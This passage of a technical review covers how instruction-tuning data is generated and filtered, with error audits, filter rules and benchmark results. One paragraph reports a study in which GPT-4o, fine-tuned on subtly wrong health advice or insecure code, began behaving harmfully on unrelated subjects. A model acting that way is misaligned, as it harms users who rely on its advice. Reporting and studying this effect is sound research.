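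Personas vary who is asking, but they don't ensure that the data covers a particular subject. To do that, a developer can list the subject's parts and request questions on each. *DS2-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) automated this, starting with only a description of the task, such as answering questions from a financial analysts' exam.

The generator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, first lists 50 keywords for the subject. From a random sample of these, it generates five concepts that a learner would need first and five more advanced ones. After 100 rounds of this, it extracts further keywords from passages of Wikipedia, scientific papers, court opinions and similar sources.

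The researchers combine each keyword with the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research that runs from remembering facts through understanding, applying, analyzing and evaluating to creating something new. For a keyword from logic, the prompt looks roughly like this:

```
Task description: [solve logical reasoning problems]
Keyword: satisfiability
Question type: Remembering - [recall of facts and definitions]
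Generate a clear question for this keyword and question type. [...]
Generated question:
```

The generator responded with a multiple-choice question about the definition of satisfiability. Other prompts are about the relationship between two keywords and use only the four middle levels. A list of 1,000 keywords would give 6,000 possible prompts with one keyword and about two million with two.

Not every combination makes a sensible question. One published example asks how "basic set operations" and "verified observation" interact in a valid argument, and it is hard to see why any of its four options would be right. The researchers kept only the questions on which at least three of the generator's five answers agreed.

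Training Mistral 7B on 6,000 generated examples for each of seven benchmarks in finance, medicine, science, logic and math raised its average score from 9.7% to 37.8%. A version of Self-Instruct that started from human-written questions on the subject reached 20.3%. Much of the improvement probably came from learning the answer format. Before training, Mistral scored 4.6% on the multiple-choice finance exam, far below random guessing, so it must usually have failed to answer in the required form.

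The results for Qwen2.5 7B are more informative, because the model could already answer in the right format. Its average rose from 49% to 55%, compared with 52% for Self-Instruct. This suggests that crossing keywords with levels helps, but by a few points rather than a factor of two.

### An empty user's turn

Magpie prompts the generator without seeds, keywords or instructions. It uses the chat template, the fixed text that software places around each message to a chat model. One marker opens the user's turn, and markers after the message close that turn and open the model's. Xu, Jiang and colleagues gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model wrote a message of the kind a user might send and then stopped. The researchers then added the remaining markers, and the model answered its own message.

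This works because a chat model still predicts the next token. In its training data, a user's request always followed the opening marker, so a request is the most likely text after that marker. Sampling makes each request different, even though the prompt never changes.

Many developers count the training error only on the model's responses, as Wang and colleagues did in Self-Instruct, so this training gives the model no direct practice at predicting what the user will write. Researchers have not fully explained why Magpie still gets good instructions from such models. Xu, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model keeps an implicit memory of the instructions it saw in training, but they leave the question to future research. The base model's earlier training probably helps too, since web text contains many examples of people asking questions.

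The researchers generated 3 million examples with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 1 million with the 70-billion-parameter version. Writing the 3 million instructions took about an hour and a half on four GPUs, and writing the responses took 50 hours. On rented hardware, 1,000 examples cost about $0.12 with the smaller model and $1.10 with the larger one. Unnatural Instructions had cost about $20 per 1,000.

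To compare Magpie with Self-Instruct, the researchers ran both methods with the 8-billion-parameter chat model as the generator and used the data to train the base version of that model. They report a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with a GPT model as the judge and an adjustment for the length of the answers:

| Training data | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, 8B generator | 100,000 | 7.2% |
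| Magpie, 8B generator, unfiltered | 300,000 | 22.0% |
| Magpie, 70B generator, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1% |
| Meta's own training | over 10 million | 22.9% |

The Magpie datasets are three times as large as the Self-Instruct one, but size is unlikely to explain the gap. GenQA, another synthetic dataset in the same comparison, has more than 6 million conversations and produced a win rate of only 9.1%. An empty user turn therefore seems a much better prompt than a list of seeds when the generator is a well-trained chat model.

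The results were worse in math. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the student trained on the filtered data scored 47.9%, while Meta's own chat model scored 71.7%. With an empty prompt, the generator tends to produce the requests to which it assigns the highest probability, and more than half of these were requests for information. Getting more math requests required putting a description of a math assistant before the user's turn. Adding 150,000 examples of math, code and reasoning raised the GSM8K score to 63.1%. An empty prompt can therefore be enough for training a general assistant, but a developer who needs a particular skill still has to specify it in the prompt.

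The method also requires control over the raw text that goes into the model, so it mainly suits models with public weights. But it lets outside researchers approximate instruction data that the model's developer has kept private.

### A document and a question someone once asked

In all of the methods so far, the generator answers largely from memory, so it can invent facts. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) has the generator take its answers from documents instead. It also bases the instructions on real people's questions, so the generator has less to make up in the instructions too.

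The researchers collected about 21.5 million questions and requests, mostly from Stack Exchange, Reddit and a dataset of search-engine questions. After removing harmful requests and those that overlapped with benchmarks, they used a small model to turn about 18 million of them into templates by replacing the specific details with descriptions. PromptSource's contributors had written 2,073 templates by hand. Another model then searched for templates that suited each document, and the generator received a prompt of roughly this form:

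```
Fill in the template to make a realistic question about the document.
[what to do if the template does not fit]
[other requirements]
Instruction template: [a template]
Compatible document: [a web document]
```

One of the published examples began with a message from an online diabetes forum:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Template | what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have? |
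| Document | A message in which people with diabetes argue about how often to floss |
| Instruction | what effects does diabetes have? |
| Output | Diabetes has several effects, including being often accompined by severe periodontal disease [...] |

At least 80% of each answer had to come from the document. To save computing time, the generator wrote only the beginning and end of a long quotation, and a program copied the words in between. A judge model then scored each example from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 4.

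The diabetes example shows a limit of this approach. The answer repeats the forum message's misspelling of "accompanied" and mainly describes what diabetes does to the mouth, because that was the subject of the message. Someone who asked the question without seeing the document would expect a much fuller answer. Copying from the document reduces the risk that the generator invents something, but it also carries the document's errors and omissions into the training data.

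The finished dataset has more than a billion examples, enough to train a model from scratch. Patel and colleagues trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of this data and another on the same number of tokens from the original documents. On MixEval, a collection of questions from academic benchmarks, the model trained on the dataset scored 33.0% and the one trained on the original documents scored 24.0%. For models with 7 billion parameters, the scores were 42.6% and 33.0%, but the two models were about equal on a separate test of conversation.

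The comparison favors FineInstructions because the model trained on ordinary documents had no practice at answering questions, which developers would normally give it afterwards through instruction tuning. Patel and colleagues respond that the other synthetic methods they tested also turn documents into questions and answers, and the best of these scored 27.1% at the smaller size. That is good evidence that the templates and copied answers improve on earlier ways of converting documents. But most developers are choosing between this method and ordinary training followed by instruction tuning, and the evidence doesn't settle whether the method is better.

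The data is also less varied than one might expect from 18 million templates. About half of the instructions come from the search-engine questions, and only 6.4% set a task, such as writing a critique, instead of asking for information. Math and code together make up less than 1%. To train an assistant that can write and program, a developer would have to select the examples carefully or add data from another method.

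### Designs in recent training reports

Alpaca, Evol-Instruct, Persona Hub and Magpie all date from before 2025, and much stronger generators have since replaced the ones they used, but some of their designs are still in use. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how China Telecom trained a family of models on about 4 million instruction examples. In a step the developers call "Synthetic Instruction Evolution", a stronger model rewrote simple instructions into difficult ones by adding complex constraints, which is essentially Evol-Instruct's best-known operation. The developers also labeled their instructions with a three-level taxonomy of more than 20 subject areas. They used it to organize the data and do not describe crossing its categories in a prompt, which DS2-Instruct does.

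One company's report is limited evidence about the industry, but there are other signs that personas remain in use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) contains 6 million imaginary Americans whose characteristics match census statistics. This approach lets a developer choose the population first, whereas Persona Hub took its personas from web data, which overrepresents some groups. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (August 2026) presents a million shopper personas, each with about five search queries.

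## How much of the generated data is wrong, and does it matter?

In both of the 2022 datasets, only a little over half of the examples the researchers checked were valid in every part. The models trained on them still became much better at following instructions, and both teams argued that even invalid examples can be useful. Later experiments partly support this claim. Noisy data often helps a model that has a lot to learn, but cleaner data usually helps more, and errors can make a capable model worse.

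### The two audits

Honovich and colleagues checked 200 random examples from the core of Unnatural Instructions and judged 113 correct (56.5%). Nine had an instruction that made no sense (4.5%), 35 had an input that did not fit the instruction (17.5%), and 43 had a wrong output (21.5%).

For Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 instructions with one example each, and one of the researchers judged the instruction, input, and output separately. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. All three were valid in 54%.

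These percentages are not directly comparable. Unnatural Instructions counts each example once, so an example with an unsuitable input is not counted among the wrong outputs, even if its output is also wrong. In Self-Instruct, one example can fail all three questions. Much of the gap between Self-Instruct's 42% unacceptable outputs and Unnatural Instructions' 21.5% wrong outputs comes from this difference in counting.

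A fairer comparison uses only the examples with a valid instruction and input. Unnatural Instructions had 156 of these, and 113 (72%) had a correct output. In Self-Instruct, between 71% and 79% of the sample must have had a valid instruction and input, so between 68% and 76% of those had a correct output. The two generators therefore seem to have produced correct outputs at about the same rate, although different people judged them. The difference between 54% and 56.5% is also not meaningful, because samples of 200 have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

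Both audits show that writing a task is easier than carrying it out. More than 90% of the instructions made sense, but roughly three in ten outputs were wrong even when the instruction and input were sensible. This is unsurprising, because a model can choose from many sensible instructions, but the one it writes often has only one right answer.

### What the errors look like

These three invalid examples come from Self-Instruct, in shortened form:

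| Main fault | Instruction and input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "The house on fire! go!" | Fill a pan with water from the kitchen tap and put out the fire. |
| Input | Find the person with the highest salary from their interview answers. Person 1: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Person 2: 7, 8, 9, 10, 11. [...] | Highest salary |
| Output | How can someone buy a car with bitcoin without revealing their identity? | The buyer leaves the payment unsigned, and the seller signs it with the seller's own key. |

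The first instruction is not a recognizable task. In the second example, nothing connects the numbers to anyone's salary, so no answer could be right. The third is a reasonable question with a confident, technical answer, but the method would fail because a bitcoin payment needs a signature from the coins' owner.

A faulty instruction or input often leads to a bad output, as in the first two examples, but not always. GPT-3 also wrote an instruction to check whether any of your friends enjoy football or chess, and answered it with a short program. The annotator rejected the instruction but accepted the program. Cases like this explain why 58% of the outputs were acceptable when only 54% of the examples had a valid instruction, input and output.

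Some of the judgments about which answers are wrong are debatable. For example, Honovich and colleagues marked "False" as the wrong answer to whether Santa Claus lives at the North Pole, but a reader who takes the question literally might accept it.

### Whether invalid examples still teach

Wang and colleagues note that most of the faulty examples have the right format or are partly correct. Honovich and colleagues make a similar argument using a puzzle about capital cities. According to its instruction, the model will be given a list of countries and their capitals and must say which country each clue refers to. But the input contains only the clue "This capital city is on two different continents", and the output is "Istanbul, Turkey". They counted the example as invalid because the list was missing, but noted that the answer fits the clue.

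Istanbul does not quite fit the clue. It lies in both Europe and Asia, but the capital of Turkey is Ankara. A student model could still learn from this example to answer a clue with a place name, but it would also learn a mistake about geography.

The jump in GPT-3's score after training on Self-Instruct is stronger evidence that a dataset can be very useful even when nearly half of its examples are invalid. But the valid examples could have produced all of that improvement. Testing whether the errors did any harm required a cleaner version of the same data.

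Wang and colleagues made a new version of the dataset by having the stronger text-davinci-003 rewrite every output, leaving the instructions and inputs unchanged. GPT-3 trained on the new version did 10% better in human ratings on 252 practical tasks, such as writing emails and programming. Adding more of the original data had almost stopped helping after about 16,000 instructions, so better outputs produced a gain that more data did not. The stronger model probably also wrote clearer and fuller answers, though, so correctness may account for only part of the 10%.

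Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested wrong answers more directly. For most of their tests, they had Gemma 2 27B write 64 worked solutions to each problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then trained smaller models on solutions with right answers, solutions with wrong answers, or solutions written by people. These are the best scores for the smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters:

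| Test | Human solutions | Generated, wrong answers | Generated, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | none available | 16% | 36% |

Training on generated solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on human-written solutions in all three tests that included both. It worked worse than training on solutions with right answers from the same generator, except on GSM8K, where the difference was small and each dataset had only 594 examples.

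The researchers suggest two reasons why the wrong solutions helped. First, many were mostly sound. Of ten they read closely, six had only minor problems. Second, the generated solutions were closer to what the student would have written itself, which made them easier to learn from. Training the student on human solutions paraphrased by Gemma 27B, instead of the originals, raised its MATH score from 17% to 20%, even though Gemma was instructed to keep the solutions correct and add nothing. The comparison with human solutions therefore partly measures style and doesn't show that errors help.

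Chandra and colleagues also had the generator write thoroughly bad solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with good ones. The student model scored 12% on MATH before training. After training, it scored 23% with no bad solutions, 18% when a quarter were bad, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were. The mixture with a quarter of bad solutions therefore still helped, but only a little over half as much as clean data did, and training on bad solutions alone was worse than no training.

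### Why the effect of errors varies

In some experiments, removing errors helped little. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting wrong generated answers, or replacing them with correct rewrites, improved results by less than 2% overall. The commercial models that wrote the answers were usually right, which left few errors to fix.

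In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tried many ways of checking and filtering answers to math, programming and science questions, and none significantly improved a student model with 7 billion parameters. This is good evidence that filtering is not always worth the effort, but weaker evidence that errors are harmless, because an imperfect filter also discards good answers and changes the mix of questions.

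The effect of an error also depends on which part of the example is wrong. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) altered the wording of varying shares of the training instructions, from none to all. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored between 80.0% and 81.1% on GSM8K in every case. Garbled instructions may do little damage because the student learns to produce the output, not the instruction. But the model scored 79.9% before this training, so the noise had little improvement to undo.

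Errors in generated data can lower test scores and also cause harmful behavior on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on mixtures of good and deliberately bad responses. The model began to show mildly harmful behavior on other subjects when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. With computer code, this happened when 75% was insecure. Accidental errors, such as a wrong capital city, may not have the same effect because they are very different from consistently dangerous advice.

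*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) tested similar mixtures in four fields, but it describes the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data as dramatic in one place and insignificant in another. Its clearer result is that GPT-4o without the extra training beat nearly all of the trained versions. Base GPT-3 had to learn how to respond to an instruction at all, which even a flawed example can show. GPT-4o could already do that, so the data could improve it much less and harm it more.

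### Error rates in newer data

Even with stronger generators, errors have remained common in some kinds of data, particularly examples that teach a model to use tools. In these examples, the output is a command to another program, such as a request to a weather service. Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Matters*, used ChatGPT to check two datasets that ChatGPT had generated, and found at least one error in 84.0% of the examples in ToolBench and 44.8% of those in ToolAlpaca. Their hand-labeled samples of 50 examples from each dataset suggest that the checker flagged too many, and that the true rates were nearer 79% and 37%.

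As in 2022, carrying out the task was harder than writing it. In ToolBench, 74.4% of examples had a faulty sequence of commands and 47.3% had a faulty instruction. In one example, a user asked about the weather in "a specific location", but the command was for San Francisco. Models trained on smaller, filtered versions of the datasets did as well as or better than models trained on the originals.

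*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer pipeline for generating this kind of data. The developers estimate from experience that roughly 20% to 50% of the raw items failed automatic checks or an informal review at several stages of development. The rate varied with the stage and the type of tool.

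After the researchers tightened the prompts and filters, annotators checked 100 finished examples against four criteria, and the average pass rate was 87%. Two earlier datasets, ToolACE and APIGen, averaged 90% and 80%. These averages may overstate how clean the data is. In the Self-Instruct audit, pass rates on the three questions averaged 76%, but only 54% of the examples passed all three. With an average of 87% over four criteria, anywhere from 48% to 87% of the examples could be fully valid.

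Writing the task can be harder than writing the answer. For *When2Call* (2025), a dataset about when a model should use a tool, researchers judged 94% of 150 generated answers to be good but only 82% of 100 generated questions. Some of the questions had to be impossible to answer with the tool provided, which is hard to achieve. Greenstein and colleagues generate the command first and then a request for it, because they found that the two match more often that way.

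Data for narrowly defined tasks can have very low error rates. The data for *FormalRx* (2026) consists of faulty translations of mathematics into a formal language, each labeled with one of 28 types of error. Reviewers found 196 of 200 labels correct (98%). That check is much easier to pass than the 2022 audits, which judged every part of an example and covered any task the model invented. The newer audits all concern specialized data, so they don't show how often a current generator would fail on open-ended instructions.

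### Errors that are hard to see

Many of GPT-3's mistakes were obvious, such as answering "What is your salary?" with a piece of code. Stronger models make more errors that look like good answers. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, Gemma 27B had to count the ways to choose four courses from six if English and at least one of two math courses were required. It counted the three programs that include both math courses, then counted the same three twice more under different descriptions, and so reached the correct total of nine by coincidence. The researchers read ten solutions with correct final answers and found that four were fundamentally flawed. A check of the final answer would have accepted all four.

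Such errors can remain in a dataset for years. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) re-examined samples from two widely used datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, and found errors in about 42% of the examples in each. People wrote FOLIO and GPT-4 generated MALLS, so human-written data can have this problem too. Correcting the samples raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points, because the models had often been right when the reference answer was wrong.

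*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) traced errors of this kind from the data into a student model. Gemini 1.0 Pro, now an old and fairly weak model, generated 2,676 conversations about studying abroad. All passed the format checks, and none were duplicates. But when a model judge compared 40 random answers with outside sources, it found a clear factual error in 11, or 16 if less certain cases count. With such a small sample and only one judge, the true error rate could be much higher or lower.

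One generated answer suggested that international students in Australia may qualify for Medicare, the public health system, after 12 months. They generally do not qualify, and their visas require them to have private cover. Mistral 7B answered a question about this correctly before training on the data, but afterwards it told students they would be eligible after six months.

In a blind comparison on 50 test questions, a model judge preferred the untrained model's answers 23 times and the trained model's nine times. But the trained model's answers had become more similar to Gemini's, so a score based on that similarity would have shown an improvement.

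## What can rule-based filters catch?

A rule-based filter is a fixed test that a program can apply without a model's judgment, such as a length limit or a search for duplicates. These filters take little compute and are good at removing broken, repeated or impossible tasks, but most of them don't test whether an answer is right. Both 2022 audits sampled data that had already passed such filters, so the auditors counted only errors that the rules had missed.

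### The founding filters

The two original datasets used nine rules between them:

| Dataset | What the rule removes | Fault it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions | Examples without an instruction, input or constraints line | Text that strayed from the template |
| | Copies of a seed example | Repeating the prompt |
| | Examples with the same instruction and input as another | Repeating earlier output |
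| | Empty outputs | Nothing for the student to learn |
| Self-Instruct | Instructions with a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or more against any instruction in the pool | Near repeats |
| | Instructions with words such as "image", "picture" or "graph" | Tasks that a text-only model can't do |
| | Very short or very long instructions | Fragments and rambling |
| | Identical examples, and examples with the same input but different outputs | Repeats and contradictions |
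| | Outputs that repeat the input | No attempt at the task |

Honovich and colleagues describe their filtering as minimal. Their duplicate rules require an exact match, so a seed example with one word changed would pass. They ran the first three rules before generating any outputs, so they didn't pay for outputs to tasks they would have discarded.

In Self-Instruct, the only filtering rule that has much to do with correctness removes examples with the same instruction and input but different outputs. If GPT-3 gave two different answers to the same sum, at least one must be wrong. But the rule only works on instructions with more than one example, and at least 43% of the instructions in the finished dataset have only one. It also removes good data when a task allows many answers, such as writing a poem.

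The rule against repeating the input can also discard correct examples. When a task is to correct the grammar of a sentence that has no mistakes, the right output is a copy of the input. GPT-3 tended to write grammatical sentences for grammar tasks, so this case may have been fairly common.

Banning words is even less precise. Stanford's *generate instruction* script for Alpaca bans 18 words and phrases, including "map", "plot", "draw", "music", "file" and "go to". This would exclude requests to summarize the plot of a novel, suggest music for a wedding or decide which university to go to. "Describe what you see in this photo" would pass, because "photo" isn't on the list.

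The script also drops instructions of three words or fewer, so "Tell a joke" fails and "Tell me a joke" passes. Other rules exclude instructions that begin with punctuation, with a character outside the basic English set, or with "Write a program", a phrase that the generator tended to add to existing instructions. Losing some good examples is usually acceptable when a developer can generate another for a cent or two. The greater risk is that the rules remove a whole kind of task, such as anything to do with music.

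### Measuring word overlap

Self-Instruct's similarity rule uses ROUGE-L, the same word-overlap score that researchers used to test the student models. The score is usually the harmonic mean of the shares of each text that match. For instructions of *m* and *n* words, where LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence (shared words in the same order, with gaps allowed), it simplifies to:

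F = 2 × LCS / (*m* + *n*)

Three pairs of instructions show how the rule works at a threshold of 0.7:

| Already in the pool | New instruction | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about the sea | Write a short poem about the sea | 2 × 6 / (6 + 7) | 0.92 | Dropped |
| Write a poem about the sea | Compose verses on the ocean | 2 × 1 / (6 + 5) | 0.18 | Kept |
| List three causes of the French Revolution | List three causes of the Russian Revolution | 2 × 6 / (7 + 7) | 0.86 | Dropped |

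Dropping the request for a short poem makes sense, since it adds almost nothing. The filter keeps the request for verses on the ocean because the only word it shares with the original is "the", even though the two tasks are nearly the same. The questions about the French and Russian revolutions need completely different answers, but the filter drops one of them because they differ by only one word.

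Changing the threshold can't fix both mistakes, because any threshold low enough to drop the ocean verses would also drop the Russian Revolution example.

Longer instructions leave more room for this kind of mistake. The average instruction in Self-Instruct has about 16 words. If two instructions of that length differ in four words and match in the other 12, they score 0.75, and the filter drops the newer one. Yet four words can easily change a task's subject completely. The rule therefore selects for new wording more than for new tasks, although the two often go together in practice.

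### Order and cost

Wang and colleagues compared each new instruction with those already in the pool, so the result depends on the order in which GPT-3 wrote them. Suppose GPT-3 also wrote "Write a short story about the moon". This scores 0.71 against the instruction to write a short poem about the sea, but only 0.62 against "Write a poem about the sea". If the plain poem comes first, the filter drops the short poem and keeps the story, which leaves two tasks. If the short poem comes first, the filter drops both of the others, which leaves one. The 175 human-written tasks were in the pool from the start, so the filter could never drop one of them in favor of a generated instruction.

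Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation as the dataset grows. The 52,445 instructions that Self-Instruct kept form about 1.4 billion pairs, and the program also had to compare the instructions it rejected. The usual way to find the longest common subsequence is to fill in a grid with one cell for each pair of words, or about 250 cells for two instructions of average length. This is feasible for 50,000 instructions, but doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

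Exact copies take much less computation to find. A program can compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of each text and look for repeated hashes, without comparing texts in pairs. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a set of tools for preparing training data, uses this method for exact copies and a related one, MinHash, for near copies. MinHash breaks each text into overlapping runs of characters, each three characters long by default, and stores a compact signature for estimating how much two texts overlap.

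The developer also has to decide which parts of an example to compare. For ordinary instruction data, *CuratorKIT* computes the fingerprint from the instruction and output together, so this step keeps two different answers to the same instruction. Self-Instruct would have removed them as contradictory.

### Comparing meanings

MinHash is fast, but it measures shared text, so it has the same problem with the two revolutions as ROUGE-L. The usual fix is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Programs usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. This method uses a model only to measure similarity, and the rule for dropping an example is still a fixed threshold.

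*Fine-T2I* (2026) describes a dataset of prompts for image generators, many of which share a sentence pattern but differ in important details. The researchers chose embeddings because a word-overlap filter could have removed such prompts by mistake. They treated two prompts as duplicates if their cosine similarity was above 0.8. Even the 5.6 million prompts they kept would form about 15 trillion pairs, so they first removed duplicates within groups of prompts and then across groups. *CuratorKIT* avoids comparing every pair by using an index that quickly finds a text's probable nearest neighbors. It saves the index between runs, so a later run can't add the same task again.

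Embeddings should show that a poem about the sea and verses on the ocean are nearly the same request. It is less clear that a filter using them would keep both tasks about revolutions, because each asks for the causes of a revolution and a single embedding has to summarize the whole sentence. The order of the examples can also still affect which ones are kept. *STELLAR-E* (2026), which calls this kind of filtering standard practice, goes through the examples one at a time and keeps those that are different enough.

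Similarity thresholds are often arbitrary. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which covers the evaluation of Russian-speaking models, removes synthetic instructions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 and then those with a character-overlap score above 0.8, comparing only instructions for the same type of task. It also measures how similar expert-written instructions are to each other and uses the 95th percentile as a threshold for each type. This threshold is easier to defend than a round number because it is based on how much people repeat themselves.

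Removing similar examples seems to do little harm. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling family of models, developers could remove the most similar 10% to 20% of their instruction data without hurting core abilities. This suggests that the removed examples were redundant. Leaving them out saves computing time, but the result is not evidence that the model improved.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) warns that word overlap and embeddings each capture only part of the variation in a dataset and can miss repeated patterns of reasoning. For example, a thousand word problems about different people buying different things may all require a multiplication followed by a subtraction.

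### Running the program

When the output is a computer program, a filter can test it by running it. *ROBO-INSTRUCT* (Hu, Guha and colleagues, 2024) did this with programs for a service robot that had eight commands, such as going to a place, picking something up and asking a person a question. Llama 3 generated tasks in the style of Self-Instruct and wrote a program for each one. About 51% of the programs contained an error on the first attempt. In some, the robot tried to pick up an object that wasn't there or to carry two at once.

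An ordinary simulator needs a list of rooms and objects in advance, which was impractical here because a set of 5,000 generated examples mentioned about 1,000 different places and 1,000 different objects. The researchers instead built a simulator that adds things to its world when a program mentions them. If a program checks whether there is an apple in the room, the simulator picks yes or no at random. If the answer is no and the program has the robot pick up the apple anyway, the program fails. The researchers ran each program 100 times to cover different outcomes.

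This can find mistakes that a human reader might overlook. In one rejected program, the robot collects toys and takes them to the living room. It leaves the first toy there and returns with a second, but doesn't put it down because the room already has a toy. The program then fails when the robot tries to pick up a third toy while still holding the second.

When a program failed, Llama 3 tried again, up to three times. Even after ten retries, about 15% of the instructions still had no valid program. A model then compared each program that passed with its instruction and rewrote the instruction to match.

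The researchers tested each step by training Code Llama, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the resulting data:

| Training data | Test tasks solved | Programs that failed to run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 38.3% |
| Self-Instruct | 55% | 20.9% |
| Self-Instruct without unsolvable tasks | 60% | 23.4% |
| The same, with instructions rewritten | 58.75% | 23.4% |
| The same, with programs checked instead | 63.75% | 14.1% |
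| Full method, with both steps | 68.75% | 17.1% |

A task counted as unsolvable if Llama 3 never produced a program for it that ran successfully. Removing these tasks raised the score by 5 points, and checking the programs added almost 4 more. Rewriting the instructions helped only when the researchers had also checked the programs. The benchmark has 16 tasks, so differences of a few points are uncertain. But the full method beat Self-Instruct by 6 to 14 points on all four models the researchers trained.

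The last two rows of the table show the limit of program checking. The student solved more tasks with the full method than with program checking alone, even though more of its programs failed to run. A program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. If the instruction is to bring an apple and the program sends the robot to the kitchen and stops, the simulator finds no error. Hu and colleagues needed a model to deal with such mismatches, and they chose to change the instruction because they had already checked the program.

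Rules also have to suit the subject. Stanford banned the phrase "go to" to exclude tasks that a chatbot can't do, but the same ban would remove a large share of tasks for a robot that moves between rooms.

### Checking stated constraints

A program can check whether an essay has fewer than 300 words or mentions "harbor" three times, so developers can add such constraints to a writing task and keep only the responses that meet them.

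*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a dataset of this kind. Each prompt combines a writing task, such as a tutorial or a professional email, with one to five constraints from a list of 37 types. The developers wrote code to check each type. They generated responses with an open-weight OpenAI model that has 120 billion parameters, and kept only those that met every constraint.

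This filtering changed the mix of tasks. Prompts with a single constraint accounted for 41.5% of the total but about half of the responses that passed, presumably because one constraint is easier to meet than five. Removing duplicates then reduced their share to 22%, since the number of ways to write a prompt with one constraint is limited. A developer who wants a particular mix therefore needs to measure it after filtering.

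Writing a separate check for each of 37 types is manageable, but a larger variety of constraints requires a model to write the checks, and those can be wrong too. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a pipeline for Russian in which a model wrote new constraints. For each constraint, the developers generated eight candidate checking functions, with three test cases per function. After an earlier round of filtering, 50,000 constraints remained. The developers then removed functions that checked a different condition from the one in the instruction. This left about one in seven constraints without a reliable check, reducing the total to 43,000.

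Simple constraints cause fewer problems. *VerIF* (2025) used model-written code to check length, format and keywords, and the researchers found almost no errors when they read the code. A model checked the softer requirements directly. The dataset has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, so many instructions probably need both kinds of check.

Limiting the data to what code can easily check has a drawback. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested models on 58 new constraints, found that most models did poorly, and concluded that they had overfitted to the small set of constraints in existing benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* follows the categories of one such benchmark, IFEval, so its data could encourage the same overfitting. Training on a wider range of constraints should help, but then more of the checks will be hard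 to write.

### The right form with the wrong answer

Developers still use the 2022 rules. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.datagen.self_instruct.self_instruct*, part of an open-source library, has default filters for length, keywords, punctuation, non-English text and ROUGE similarity. In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on math problems that it had written itself, starting from 500 existing ones. They used three of the same rules to drop problems that were too similar to earlier ones, were too short or too long, or contained words such as "image" or "graph". They also filtered by answer agreement.

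With all the filters, training raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 47.6% to 52.6%. Without the length rule, the score stayed at 47.6%. It was 48.0% without the keyword rule and 48.8% without the similarity rule. These gaps are surprisingly large for such simple rules, and with only 500 problems, part of them could be chance. But removing any one rule also lowered the score on all four other math benchmarks, so the rules probably helped.

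Rule-based filters may matter more when the model's new problems become examples in later prompts. A problem that refers to a missing graph could lead the model to write more problems like it. Self-Instruct carries the same risk because it adds generated tasks to the pool from which it draws examples.

A wrong answer in the right form passes all of these rules. For example, GPT-3's unworkable method for buying a car anonymously with bitcoin passes because the question is of normal length, makes sense and contains no banned words, and the answer doesn't repeat the question. The factual errors in Hosen's study-abroad data also passed format and duplicate checks.

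Many of the faulty examples left in Self-Instruct had the right format, probably in part because examples in the wrong format are the easiest to filter out. Stricter rules would shrink the dataset further, but there is little reason to expect a tighter length limit or a lower similarity threshold to remove a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

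## What do model-based filters add, and how reliable are they?

Fixed rules rarely catch a wrong answer that is correctly formatted, so many developers add a filter that relies on a model's judgment. The model may grade each example, answer the question again, or estimate how much a student model would learn from the example. All three can improve the student model, but none measures correctness directly, and in some tests a random sample of the same size works just as well.

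### Grading each example

The most direct approach is to have a model grade each example. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of the response in each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples from 0 to 5, then explain the rating. They kept the 9,229 examples (about 18%) that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA on them with Alpaca's original settings.

Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter student trained on filtered data with an Alpaca model of the same size on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the student won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. With GPT-4 as the judge, training on the filtered data also gave better results than training on the full dataset or on 9,229 randomly selected examples.

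Benchmarks with fixed answers showed less benefit. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter students:

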